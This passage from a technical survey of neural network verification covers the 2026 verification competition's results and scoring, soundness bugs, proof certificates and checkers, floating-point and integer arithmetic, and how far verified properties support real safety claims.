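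Some bugs of this kind can be found without a second tool or a counterexample. ACT, another verifier in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the computed bounds. In the example at the start of this section, the faulty program claims that x1 − x2 is always 0. Running the network at (1, −1) gives 2, which exposes the bug even though the property y > 0 is true. Samples rarely reach the extremes of a large region, so this check can miss bounds that are only slightly too narrow.

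### Benchmarks made from logical formulas

Edoardo Manino proposed SAT ReLU for the competition. Manino generated 100 random logical formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and translated each into a network. Each formula has between 2 and 100 true/false variables and consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", all of which must be true. Nothing needs to be hidden, because knowing whether a formula has a solution also gives the verifier's correct answer, including for the properties that hold.

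Ladner and colleagues give the size of the networks: one hidden layer with one ReLU per clause and two per variable. The following construction has that size. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The term

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

is 0 if at least one part of the clause "a or not b or c" is true, and 1 if all three are false. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true. However, the network also accepts fractions, and setting every variable to 1/2 would make y1 equal 1 for any formula with three parts per clause. The second output, y2, therefore adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The query looks for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, which exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

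In this construction every counterexample has y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, right at the limit of both conditions. If rounding raises a verifier's lower bound on y2 even slightly above 0, the verifier discards the counterexample and returns a false "holds". This may be why Tsao and Talbot found rounding errors on this benchmark.

On the SAT ReLU benchmark in 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright each answered all 100 queries correctly, while SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA one. But SAT ReLU contains only fully connected ReLU layers, so it doesn't test whether verifiers handle pooling or vision transformers correctly. For programs that verify C code, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* provides 912 examples, which cover activation functions, common layers and whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

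### What the scoring rewards

For most benchmarks in the competition, nobody knows the correct answers in advance. A false "holds" therefore earns the usual 10 points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, in which case it incurs the 150-point penalty. If the chance of that is q, returning "holds" without a proof earns on average

10·(1 − q) − 150·q,

which is positive whenever q is below 1/16. On a benchmark without known counterexamples, q is close to zero and the penalty hardly matters.

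SobolBox shows that an unsound method can score well under these rules. It samples the network, uses optimisation to look for the most extreme outputs, and returns "holds" if none of them breaks the condition. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In the 2026 main track, it received credit for 204 "holds" answers and two penalties. Many of the 204 are no doubt true, but SobolBox had not proved them.

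The vision transformer benchmark, still in use in 2026, produced a result much like Marabou's. ACT returned "holds" for all 200 properties. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, even though its developers designed the benchmark and have published methods for such networks. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Because each benchmark's score is relative to the best tool, ACT's result also reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5 out of 100. ACT may have found a better method, but its results elsewhere give reason for doubt. It proved only 1 of the 50 true properties in SAT ReLU, and on a set of image classifiers it proved 35 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Its 200 answers need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

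### The 2026 change to the tolerance rule

Even a submitted counterexample can be disputed. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the question, much as delta-weakening does, and can turn an unsat query into a sat one.

For the example network, the minimum of y on the square is 1, so the correct answer to the query y ≤ 0.999999 is unsat. But at the point (1.000001, 0), which is only 10⁻⁶ outside the square, y is 0.999998. The old rules could count both "holds" and this point as correct answers, although they contradict each other, because "holds" is right for the original query and the point is right for the relaxed one.

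Since 2026, the input must lie in the region exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the same software, and what happens next depends on the output:

- If the output breaks the requirement exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any "holds" from another tool.
- If it misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used against a "holds".

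Under the new rules, the organisers would reject the point (1.000001, 0) because it is outside the square. They would still give credit for (1, 0), where y = 1 misses the condition by 10⁻⁶. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn credit, but a near miss no longer counts as a refutation. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could still produce a "valid" counterexample to a property that holds by a tiny margin.

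### The 2026 error counts

The competition report lists how often each tool gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample. These are the figures for the main track, which had 3,373 queries, together with the answers for which each tool received credit:

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | "Holds" credited | "Violated" credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 0 |
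| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 | 998 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 | 695 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 | 759 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 | 355 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 | 898 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NNV | 0 | 1,028 | 963 |
| Bright | 0 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 0 | 632 | 1,045 |

The first column counts both false "holds" answers, which are the dangerous error, and "violated" answers whose counterexample is missing or fails the check. The second kind may be a false alarm or just a badly written file. Agate's 955 penalties are probably mostly of the second kind. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples, and none of them earned credit. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, Agate had 661 penalties and the two leading tools each found 662 real violations, so Agate had probably detected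 nearly all of those violations.

NeuralSAT's 94 penalties are harder to interpret. Of these, 86 come from the same benchmark of sentence classifiers. They could be false "holds" answers or counterexamples that failed the stricter check, and the totals don't distinguish between the two. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because the team lists exactly the same version of its code for 2026 as Kaulen and colleagues give for 2025, when NeuralSAT came second.

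The column also omits every false "holds" that no other tool refuted. If ACT's 200 answers on vision transformers were all wrong, its count would still be 10. A zero means no other tool caught an error, which is more impressive for a tool with 1,947 credited "holds" answers than for one with 632.

Known violations are a weaker test than their large number suggests, because many verifiers attack the network first and start a proof only if the attack fails. When the attack succeeds, the tool returns "violated" without running the code that produces "holds" answers. The informative cases are those where a tool misses a counterexample that another tool finds.

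### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second in 2026, close behind α,β-CROWN and with no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the program in response to their instructions. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, propose formal verification as a way to improve vibe-coded software, whereas in this case the verifier itself was vibe-coded.

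The competition gives little support for trusting such a program less than one that experts wrote line by line. The same group also entered nnenum, an older verifier it has developed for years, which finished eleventh with 58 penalties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which both have long publication records, contained the pooling bug until an outside test revealed it. A published proof that a method is sound does not show that a program implements the method correctly.

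Vibecheck's origin is irrelevant to its 1,161 "violated" answers, because the organisers checked the counterexamples by running the networks. Three pieces of evidence support its 1,947 "holds" answers. First, the 50 in SAT ReLU are correct by construction. Second, on traffic-sign classifiers and the competition's version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found at least 20 counterexamples that Vibecheck missed, and Vibecheck left those properties open instead of certifying them. Third, Vibecheck didn't receive credit for more "holds" answers than α,β-CROWN on any benchmark in the main track, so its claims don't stand out as Marabou's did in 2023 and ACT's did in 2026.

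The third point is the weakest. Vibecheck uses some of the same techniques as α,β-CROWN and also calls Gurobi. Past benchmarks and results are public, so its developers could have had the coding tool revise the program until its answers matched those of established verifiers. That would remove many bugs, but it would also tend to keep any error that those verifiers share, and it would provide little evidence about types of network that the benchmarks don't cover.

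This evidence makes Vibecheck about as credible as other tools with a clean record, and the main reason to trust any of them is that no contradiction is known. Who wrote the verifier would matter much less if each "holds" result came with a proof certificate that a small, separate program could check.

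## Proof checkers and arithmetic that matches the hardware

A proof certificate moves most of the trust from the verifier to a checker, a program that only has to check a finished proof rather than find one. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, in which bugs are inevitable, and want every unsat answer to come with a proof.

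Certificates protect against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. Protecting against rounding errors in the deployed network requires proving the property for the arithmetic that the hardware performs.

### Farkas' lemma

Once a verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the query is a list of linear constraints. If the list has a solution, anyone can confirm it by substituting the numbers. Farkas' lemma provides an equally simple check when there is no solution. Take two inequalities:

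x − y ≤ 1 and 2y − 2x ≤ −3.

If we multiply the first inequality by 2 and add the second, the variables cancel and we get 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no x and y can satisfy both. By the lemma, whenever a finite list of such inequalities has no solution, some set of non-negative multipliers produces a contradiction like this one. The multipliers, here 2 and 1, are the whole certificate. A solver may need thousands of steps to find them, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

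The multipliers don't have to be exact if the variables have bounds. With 1.9 in place of 2, the sum simplifies to y − x ≤ −11, which is still impossible when x and y both lie between −1 and 1. A solver that rounds can therefore produce a valid proof, and the checker can verify it regardless of how the solver found it.

### Marabou's proof trees

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates of this kind to the verifier Marabou. Marabou solves the linear constraints and, when they don't settle the query, splits on whether a ReLU is active or inactive. Its certificate is therefore a tree with one branch for each state and a contradiction at the end of every path.

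Here is a possible tree for the example network, y = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), and the query y ≤ 0. Let f1 and f2 be the outputs of the two ReLUs.

- **First ReLU off:** f1 = 0. Since x1 − x2 is at most 2, so is f2, and y = 3 − f2 is at least 1.
- **First on, second off:** y = 3 − x1 − x2, which is at least 1.
- **Both on:** y = 3 − 2·x1, which is at least 1.

Each of these contradicts y ≤ 0. When both ReLUs are on, the certificate stores only the multipliers 1, −1 and −1 for the equations

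y + f1 + f2 = 3, f1 − x1 − x2 = 0 and f2 − x1 + x2 = 0.

Equations, unlike inequalities, can take negative multipliers. The weighted sum is y + 2·x1 = 3, but y is at most 0 and x1 is at most 1, so the left side cannot exceed 2.

When the first ReLU is off, the argument includes a step that no linear combination can justify, because the bound f2 ≤ 2 depends on the shape of the ReLU. The certificate records such a step as a lemma, along with the rule that justifies it. Marabou and the checker must use the same list of permitted rules, fixed in advance.

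The checker then works through the tree:

1. Confirm that the constraints at the root match the query.
2. At every split, confirm that the branches cover both states of a ReLU in the network.
3. On each branch, add the equations and bounds for that state, and check every lemma against the permitted rules.
4. At the end of each path, combine the equations with the stored multipliers and confirm that the variables' bounds rule out the result.

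The check in step 2 is far more sensitive than a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. A checker rejects a tree with a single missing branch, even if the property is true, whereas a verifier could lose more than a third of its boxes on SoundnessBench before anyone saw a false "holds".

Marabou may tighten a variable's bounds thousands of times during a search, and storing a separate proof of each step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Whenever a bound improves, Marabou rewrites that bound's list so that the multipliers derive the new bound directly from the constraints of the current branch. Marabou can then discard the intermediate steps.

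### How often the certificates failed

Isac and colleagues tested this on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned unsat for 113 of the 180 queries, and its certificates together had more than 1.46 million leaves (ends of paths). The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. The rejected leaves belonged to 16 queries, so about one certificate in seven failed as a whole.

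A property can be true even when the checker rejects a leaf of its proof. Isac and colleagues passed all 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each of them in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right in these cases, although some steps in its proofs were wrong. Solvers like cvc5 are much too slow to verify a whole network, but they can repair the few small parts of a proof where a faster solver made a numerical mistake.

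Producing the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. Checking them was faster than solving the queries "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which presumably means that checking took about a third as long. The 5.7% figure probably understates the slowdown, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, which are meant to make it faster.

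Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search, also produces no proof, but it was left on. The certificates therefore start from the simplified query. If a bug in preprocessing made a bound too tight, the checker would accept that bound as given.

### Shorter proofs

A certificate can be enormous because the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A better format is unlikely to remove this problem entirely. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so if every unsat answer had a polynomial-size certificate that a checker could process in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

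Individual proofs can still be much shorter than the ones verifiers first produce, because a search derives many facts that the final contradictions don't depend on. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) traces which facts each contradiction depends on, deletes the rest, and then looks for dependencies that the proof can do without. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. The paper reports that this added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

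Another way to shorten a proof is to prove something about a smaller network. The verifier CORA can merge neurons with similar bounds and replace their contribution to the next layer with an interval. In the example network, we could replace the second ReLU with the interval [0, 2], which contains all its possible outputs:

y = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − (some number between 0 and 2).

The lowest value of this expression is −1. This proves y > −1.5 but not y > 0, for which the smaller network has a false counterexample. The program would then have to put the second ReLU back and try again.

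*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates for this method. Each certificate has two parts. The first is a proof that the smaller network's outputs always include the original's, which here means that ReLU(x1 − x2) lies between 0 and 2. The second is an ordinary Marabou proof about the smaller network. Without the first part, a bug in the merging step could make the Marabou proof worthless. Elboher and colleagues call this work in progress and leave the implementation and evaluation for later, so the saving is only expected so far.

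### A checker with exact arithmetic

Marabou's own checker is part of Marabou, is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it may itself contain bugs or round in the wrong direction. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). Their version uses exact arithmetic, and Imandra can prove statements about its code, including the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on.

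Exact arithmetic is much slower than floating-point arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest implementing the same checking algorithm in several languages, some favouring precision and others speed. A developer could then use the fast checker for everyday checks and the exact one for the final network, when a longer wait matters less.

After an exact checker accepts a certificate, the user still has to trust Imandra, any preprocessing that the proof leaves out, and the translation of the requirement into a query. The certificate also applies only to the network as a function on real numbers. A valid certificate can therefore prove a minimum of 1 for the version of the example network that adds and subtracts 2^24, even though that version can output 0 in binary32.

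### A rounding allowance for any order of addition

If the result of an addition or multiplication is not too large or too small for the format, the computer returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u. For binary32, u is 2^−24. The standard bound on rounding error follows from this and holds for any order of addition.

Suppose a machine adds n numbers. Whatever order it uses, each number passes through at most n − 1 additions and picks up one factor of this kind at each. The computed sum can therefore differ from the exact one by at most

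((1 + u)^(n−1) − 1) · (the sum of the numbers' absolute values).

A dot product multiplies each input by its weight before adding, so every term goes through one more operation and the exponent is n. *TAO* (2025) gives the more common textbook form, which replaces the first factor with m·u/(1 − m·u), where m is the exponent. This replacement is slightly larger but easier to compute, and it requires m·u to be less than 1.

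For the example network in binary32, the final sum 3 − f1 − f2 has three terms whose absolute values add up to at most 7. Two additions give a factor of about 2·2^−24, so the rounding error in this sum is at most about 8 × 10^−7. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can each be off by about 10^−7. With these errors included, the computed y is within about 1.1 × 10^−6 of the exact value. Since the exact minimum is 1, the property y > 0 holds on any machine that rounds in the standard way, regardless of the order in which it adds the terms.

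The version that adds and subtracts 2^24 has five terms, whose absolute values sum to about 2^25. The four additions give a factor of about 4·2^−24, so the allowance is about 8. This is larger than the margin of 1, so a verifier that uses the allowance correctly does not certify the network. It doesn't need to search for the bad order or detect the trick.

The calculation also suggests how to combine the two repairs. Marabou could produce a certificate that y is greater than 0.00001, and a separate bound could show that rounding changes y by less than that. Together, these results would prove that y is positive in the deployed network. For large networks, however, the layer-by-layer allowance for rounding can exceed any margin the verifier can prove.

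### Verifiers for the computed network

GPUPoly tries to build an allowance for rounding error into bound propagation. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), it replaces every coefficient in its linear bounds with an interval and rounds the intervals outward. It also moves the terms of every sum outward to the next representable number, to allow for different orders of addition. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

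GPUPoly aims to cover every rounding mode and every order of addition, but its correction seems too small for that. Szász and colleagues used the sum of nine 1s and 2^53 in binary64 against DeepZ, a similar method. Moving each of the ten terms to the next lower binary64 number reduces the total by just over 1, but a machine that starts with 2^53 can lose all nine 1s and return a total that is 9 too low. Unless GPUPoly makes some further allowance, its interval can miss that result.

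Attila Szász's group at the University of Szeged has since developed two verifiers for this problem, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. According to the February slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026), they handle sums whose result depends on the order of addition, and they are the only verifiers able to bound the errors behind the group's altered networks. The slides give no network sizes or figures for lost precision, and a full paper was still in preparation. Plain interval propagation is loose even before it allows for rounding, so FPSoundIBP will probably prove little on networks not trained for it.

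The alternative is to model each operation more closely, which limits the size of the network. FMIPVerify, from the 2024 paper *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, encodes the query as a mixed-integer program over intervals that account for rounding. Its tests used images of 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those that Murray certified. Another approach, used in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translates the network into C and runs a software verifier on it. The C code fixes the order of the operations, so the proof no longer applies if a compiler or library rearranges the sums. Murray reports that software verifiers solve few of the problems in that paper's benchmark, although the networks are small.

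### Murray's certificates

Murray started from a certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, which is formally verified but assumes that the network runs on exact real numbers. Murray added the allowance to the Lipschitz test, which certifies an image if the right class leads by more than L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

No such L exists for the network as computed, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the exact network and converts between the two kinds of arithmetic:

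1. The computed lead at the image x is close to the exact lead at x, with an error of at most E1.
2. The exact lead falls by at most L·ε between x and any permitted neighbour.
3. The computed lead at the neighbour is close to the exact lead there, with an error of at most E2.

If the computed lead at x exceeds L·ε + E1 + E2, every permitted neighbour gets the same label in floating-point arithmetic.

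To find E1 and E2, the program works through the network one layer at a time. If the values entering a layer are wrong by at most D, the values leaving it are wrong by at most α·D + β, where α is roughly the most the layer's weights can stretch any vector and β is the rounding error the layer itself adds. At each layer the program also proves that no number is too large for the format, because the rounding limit would otherwise not apply.

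Murray tested six networks with only fully connected layers. The three image classifiers from the earlier work have eight to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons. HIGGS is a particle-physics data set, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. The table gives certified accuracy in binary32:

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
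|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

For the last column, the program also ran the network in binary64, whose rounding errors are tiny, and measured the actual sizes of the values and errors near each image. Worst-case estimates assume that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, which rarely happens, so using the measurements recovers much of the loss.

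The share of inputs certified falls by far the most for the CIFAR-10 network. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one point, so network size is not the reason. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the allowance for perturbations grows with the radius ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and its norm is on average about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The loss also increases with layer width. On HIGGS, it rose from 0.42 to 5.93 points as the width went from 128 to 1,024 neurons, though using measurements kept it below 1.4.

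GPUPoly lost much more in binary32, even when Murray altered it to undercount its rounding errors. It fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.43% to 17.49% on Fashion MNIST. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances multiply through the layers. Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final lead, so it proves more despite using a cruder bound on the network. It is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly takes 92 to 547 on a graphics card.

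The certifier approved no images at the usual radii on the networks that Murray had altered with large constants, and it rejected every false certificate that the earlier searches had found. A sound tool should behave this way on such networks, but a user who sees only rejections can't tell whether the network is dangerous or merely hard to analyse.

### What the machine-checked proofs assume

Murray formalised the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, a program that accepts a theorem only after checking every step of its proof. The proofs assume that the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, exists and has nine textbook properties.

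The theory also assumes a machine that rounds each operation separately to the nearest floating-point number and keeps very small results at reduced precision instead of replacing them with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does replace them with zero in binary32 and binary64, with no supported way to prevent it. An extension of the theory to this case has been worked out only on paper. The theory does not cover tensor cores, fused operations, or activations such as tanh that, unlike ReLU, round their results.

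The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python, and Rocq has not checked it. Murray confirmed that its calculations in exact arithmetic match those of the older, verified certifier on three networks, and audited the rest. A mistake in translating the theorems into Python could still produce a false certificate. Extracting the program automatically from the Rocq proofs is the obvious remedy, but Murray leaves that for future work.

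The older certifier avoided rounding by using exact fractions, but it needed tens of hours to compute the spectral norm for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray does the heavy multiplication in binary64, bounds its error with the same dot-product formula and adds that bound to the result, so the certifier can use fast hardware and remain sound. Computing all the network's norms this way takes 19.5 seconds, and they differ from the exact-fraction bounds by less than one part in 20 billion.

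Murray developed the theory, the Rocq proofs and the Python program with two AI systems, Claude Code and ChatGPT. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks them regardless of who or what wrote them, but the Python program has no comparable protection. Rocq cannot check whether the definitions describe a real network or whether the theorem means what its author intended, so Murray audited the definitions, the assumptions and the main statements by hand.

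TorchLean and FloatLib bring this approach to Lean, another proof assistant, by defining networks and floating-point arithmetic in it. A theorem can then describe the rounded computation directly, instead of a real-number function with an allowance for rounding error. Lean guarantees that the theorem follows from the definitions. Applying the theorem to a given graphics card still requires assuming that the card computes what the definitions describe and that any unverified program used to export the network to the card is correct.

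### Integer networks

Much of the difficulty disappears if the network uses integers. Quantised networks store their weights and intermediate values as small integers, often 8-bit, to save memory and run on simple processors. Integer addition is exact, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as no sum is too large for the format. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 2^14 in size, so a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 100,000 such products.

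The condition about size matters because some processors replace any result above the maximum with the maximum itself. With a maximum of 127, (100 + 100) − 100 then gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100.

Each layer's results also have to be scaled back down to 8 bits, which involves rounding. Each value is rounded once, after its sum is complete, so a verifier can model this step exactly if it uses the processor's rounding rule, including whether 2.5 rounds to 2 or to 3. Some quantised networks also keep floating-point numbers for the scaling or for a few sensitive layers, which brings back the problem of floating-point rounding.

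*An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) translates every operation of a quantized network into a mixed-integer program that matches it bit for bit. The encoding is meant for control systems on processors that have only integer arithmetic. On most of the benchmarks, it solved significantly more problems than SMT solvers that reason about individual bits, and it took about a tenth of the time on the problems that both could solve. The encoding is exact, but the solver may still use floating-point numbers and tolerances, as Gurobi does, so a sound result also requires an exact solver or a checkable certificate.

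Integers also remove the need for a tolerance δ. An 8-bit sigmoid is a table with 256 entries, so Tarski's open question about the exponential function does not apply. The region contains finitely many inputs, so an exhaustive search would always end with the right answer.

The search can still take impractically long. A network with small integer weights can encode a logical formula, as in the SAT ReLU benchmark, so that when its inputs are restricted to 0 or 1, it produces a certain output exactly when they satisfy the formula. Finding a counterexample is therefore NP-hard for integer networks too. Since anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks on real numbers.

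Quantisation also changes the network. According to Szász's slides, lower precision often makes a model considerably less accurate. A proof about the original network doesn't carry over to the quantised version, so an engineer has to quantise first and then verify the version the processor will run.

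## How much of a safety claim a sound answer covers

A "holds" answer proves only what the specification states, even if an engineer verifies the exact version of the network that the processor runs and an exact checker accepts the certificate. People want to know whether an aircraft will avoid a collision, or whether a chatbot will admit that it is a machine. Inferring such a claim from the proved statement takes several more steps, and the verifier checks none of them.

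### ACAS Xu: a specification with a clear meaning

ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, is the field's oldest benchmark and one of the easiest to interpret. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong left or right turns. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

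Ladner and colleagues describe ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. Some of these took days to answer when researchers first posed them, but the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

Property 3 is the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing in. Every input is a physical quantity, so the region is a set of possible encounters, and a pilot could judge whether the rule makes sense. A counterexample would also be a recognisable encounter.

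Even so, the rule forbids only one of the five advisories. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it, even in encounters where turning left caused the collision. The other properties rule out more mistakes, but all ten together don't imply that the aircraft stay apart. No property of the network alone could imply this, because separation also depends on how both aircraft fly after the advice.

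The VNN-LIB file format has also limited which requirements engineers can specify. Cordeiro and colleagues complained in 2025 that it could refer to only one network at a time and could not express many of the specifications users want. For example, a rule that a closer intruder must never lead to weaker advice compares two runs of the same network. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows several networks in one specification. Engineers can now write down more requirements, but they still have to identify them.

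### safeNLP: a box that stands for a sentence

A proof is much harder to interpret when the inputs have no physical meaning. The safeNLP benchmark, for example, has two networks for use with chatbots. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are. The other screens questions to medical chatbots, which might give harmful advice.

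The method comes from Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*:

1. Take a sentence that the network should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?", and generate variants by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
2. Use Sentence-BERT, a language model that places similar sentences close together, to turn each variant into a point with 30 coordinates.
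3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. Ask a verifier whether a small network, with 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters, recognises every point in the box.

A "holds" answer covers every point in the box, but the requirement is about sentences. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box also contains many points besides the variants (in 30 dimensions, it has more than a billion corners), and most of them may match no sentence. Some may match sentences with a different meaning, and a "holds" answer then proves that the network gets those sentences wrong.

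Counterexamples are just as hard to interpret. In 2026, the leading tools found 662 violations across 1,080 boxes. Each violation is a list of 30 numbers on which the network fails, but there may be no sentence that produces those numbers. Either verdict can therefore be correct about the box but misleading about language, with "violated" raising a false alarm or "holds" giving false assurance.

Sentence-BERT lies outside the proof as well. So does the chatbot, which still has to answer honestly after the classifier has recognised the question.

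### The inputs a network meets in use

Image benchmarks have a similar problem. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network normally receives only a small part of the possible inputs, and that this part usually has no precise mathematical definition. Engineers therefore approximate it with small regions around existing examples.

A certificate for one photograph might cover changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel. A photograph taken tomorrow will almost certainly differ from all the old ones by more than that, so no existing certificate will cover it. Certified accuracy only estimates how often a proof would succeed on new images that resemble the test images. An engineer could run the verifier on each new image, but a proof would then show only that nearby images get the same label, which could still be wrong.

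Some benchmarks use more realistic changes than independent shifts in every pixel. MetaRoom, which Ladner and colleagues describe, tests whether a robot's classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves, but only for movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a generative network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. Its proofs cover only the slants that network can produce, which may differ from those in people's handwriting.

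### The network inside a larger system

A network is usually one part of a larger program. Other parts turn the problem into numbers and turn the network's output into an action. People's requirements concern the problem and the action, but the verifier works only on the numbers in between. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difficulty the *embedding gap*. If the surrounding program gave an angle in degrees to an ACAS Xu network that takes radians, every certificate would remain valid, but the advice would be wrong.

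Lyapunov proofs close part of this gap for controllers, because they include the equations of motion. The specification language Vehicle takes a more general approach, passing a proved property of a network to the proof assistant Agda, where an engineer can reason about the rest of the program. Cordeiro and colleagues describe programming-language support for such combined proofs as a field that is just emerging.

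In aviation, a proof is one piece of evidence among several. For conventional flight software, the 2011 standard DO-333 lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal proofs. For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint technical report in April 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*. It explores what formal methods could contribute but does not approve any network for flight.

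Collins also supplied the competition with a realistic example, three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and read several hundred sensor values. The verifier has to prove three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
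- **If-then rules:** readings within given ranges lead to an estimate within an expected range.

Collins calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. A manufacturer could use such proofs in an application for approval, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate, which requires data from components that have worn out. The robustness and monotonicity proofs also apply only near points picked from the test data.

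### How large the verified networks are

The leading tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. These are some of the networks in that track:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | the class is the same throughout a box |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | the advice follows the engineers' rules |
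| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | the label survives small pixel changes |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | the label survives small pixel changes |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | the output stays above or below a random number |
| Image generators with a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 | the picture shows a car at the requested distance |
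| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | the label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but the benchmark has only 18 queries, and some of them change a single pixel. The vision transformers are small because the benchmark's creators cut the number of layers and attention heads so that verifiers might be able to handle them.

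The strength of a safety claim also depends on which property was verified. Most of the rows with thousands of inputs concern robustness to small pixel changes, which is easy to specify but is weak evidence of safety. Meeting the engineers' rules for ACAS Xu is much stronger evidence, and those rules apply to a network with 13,000 parameters.

### Language models

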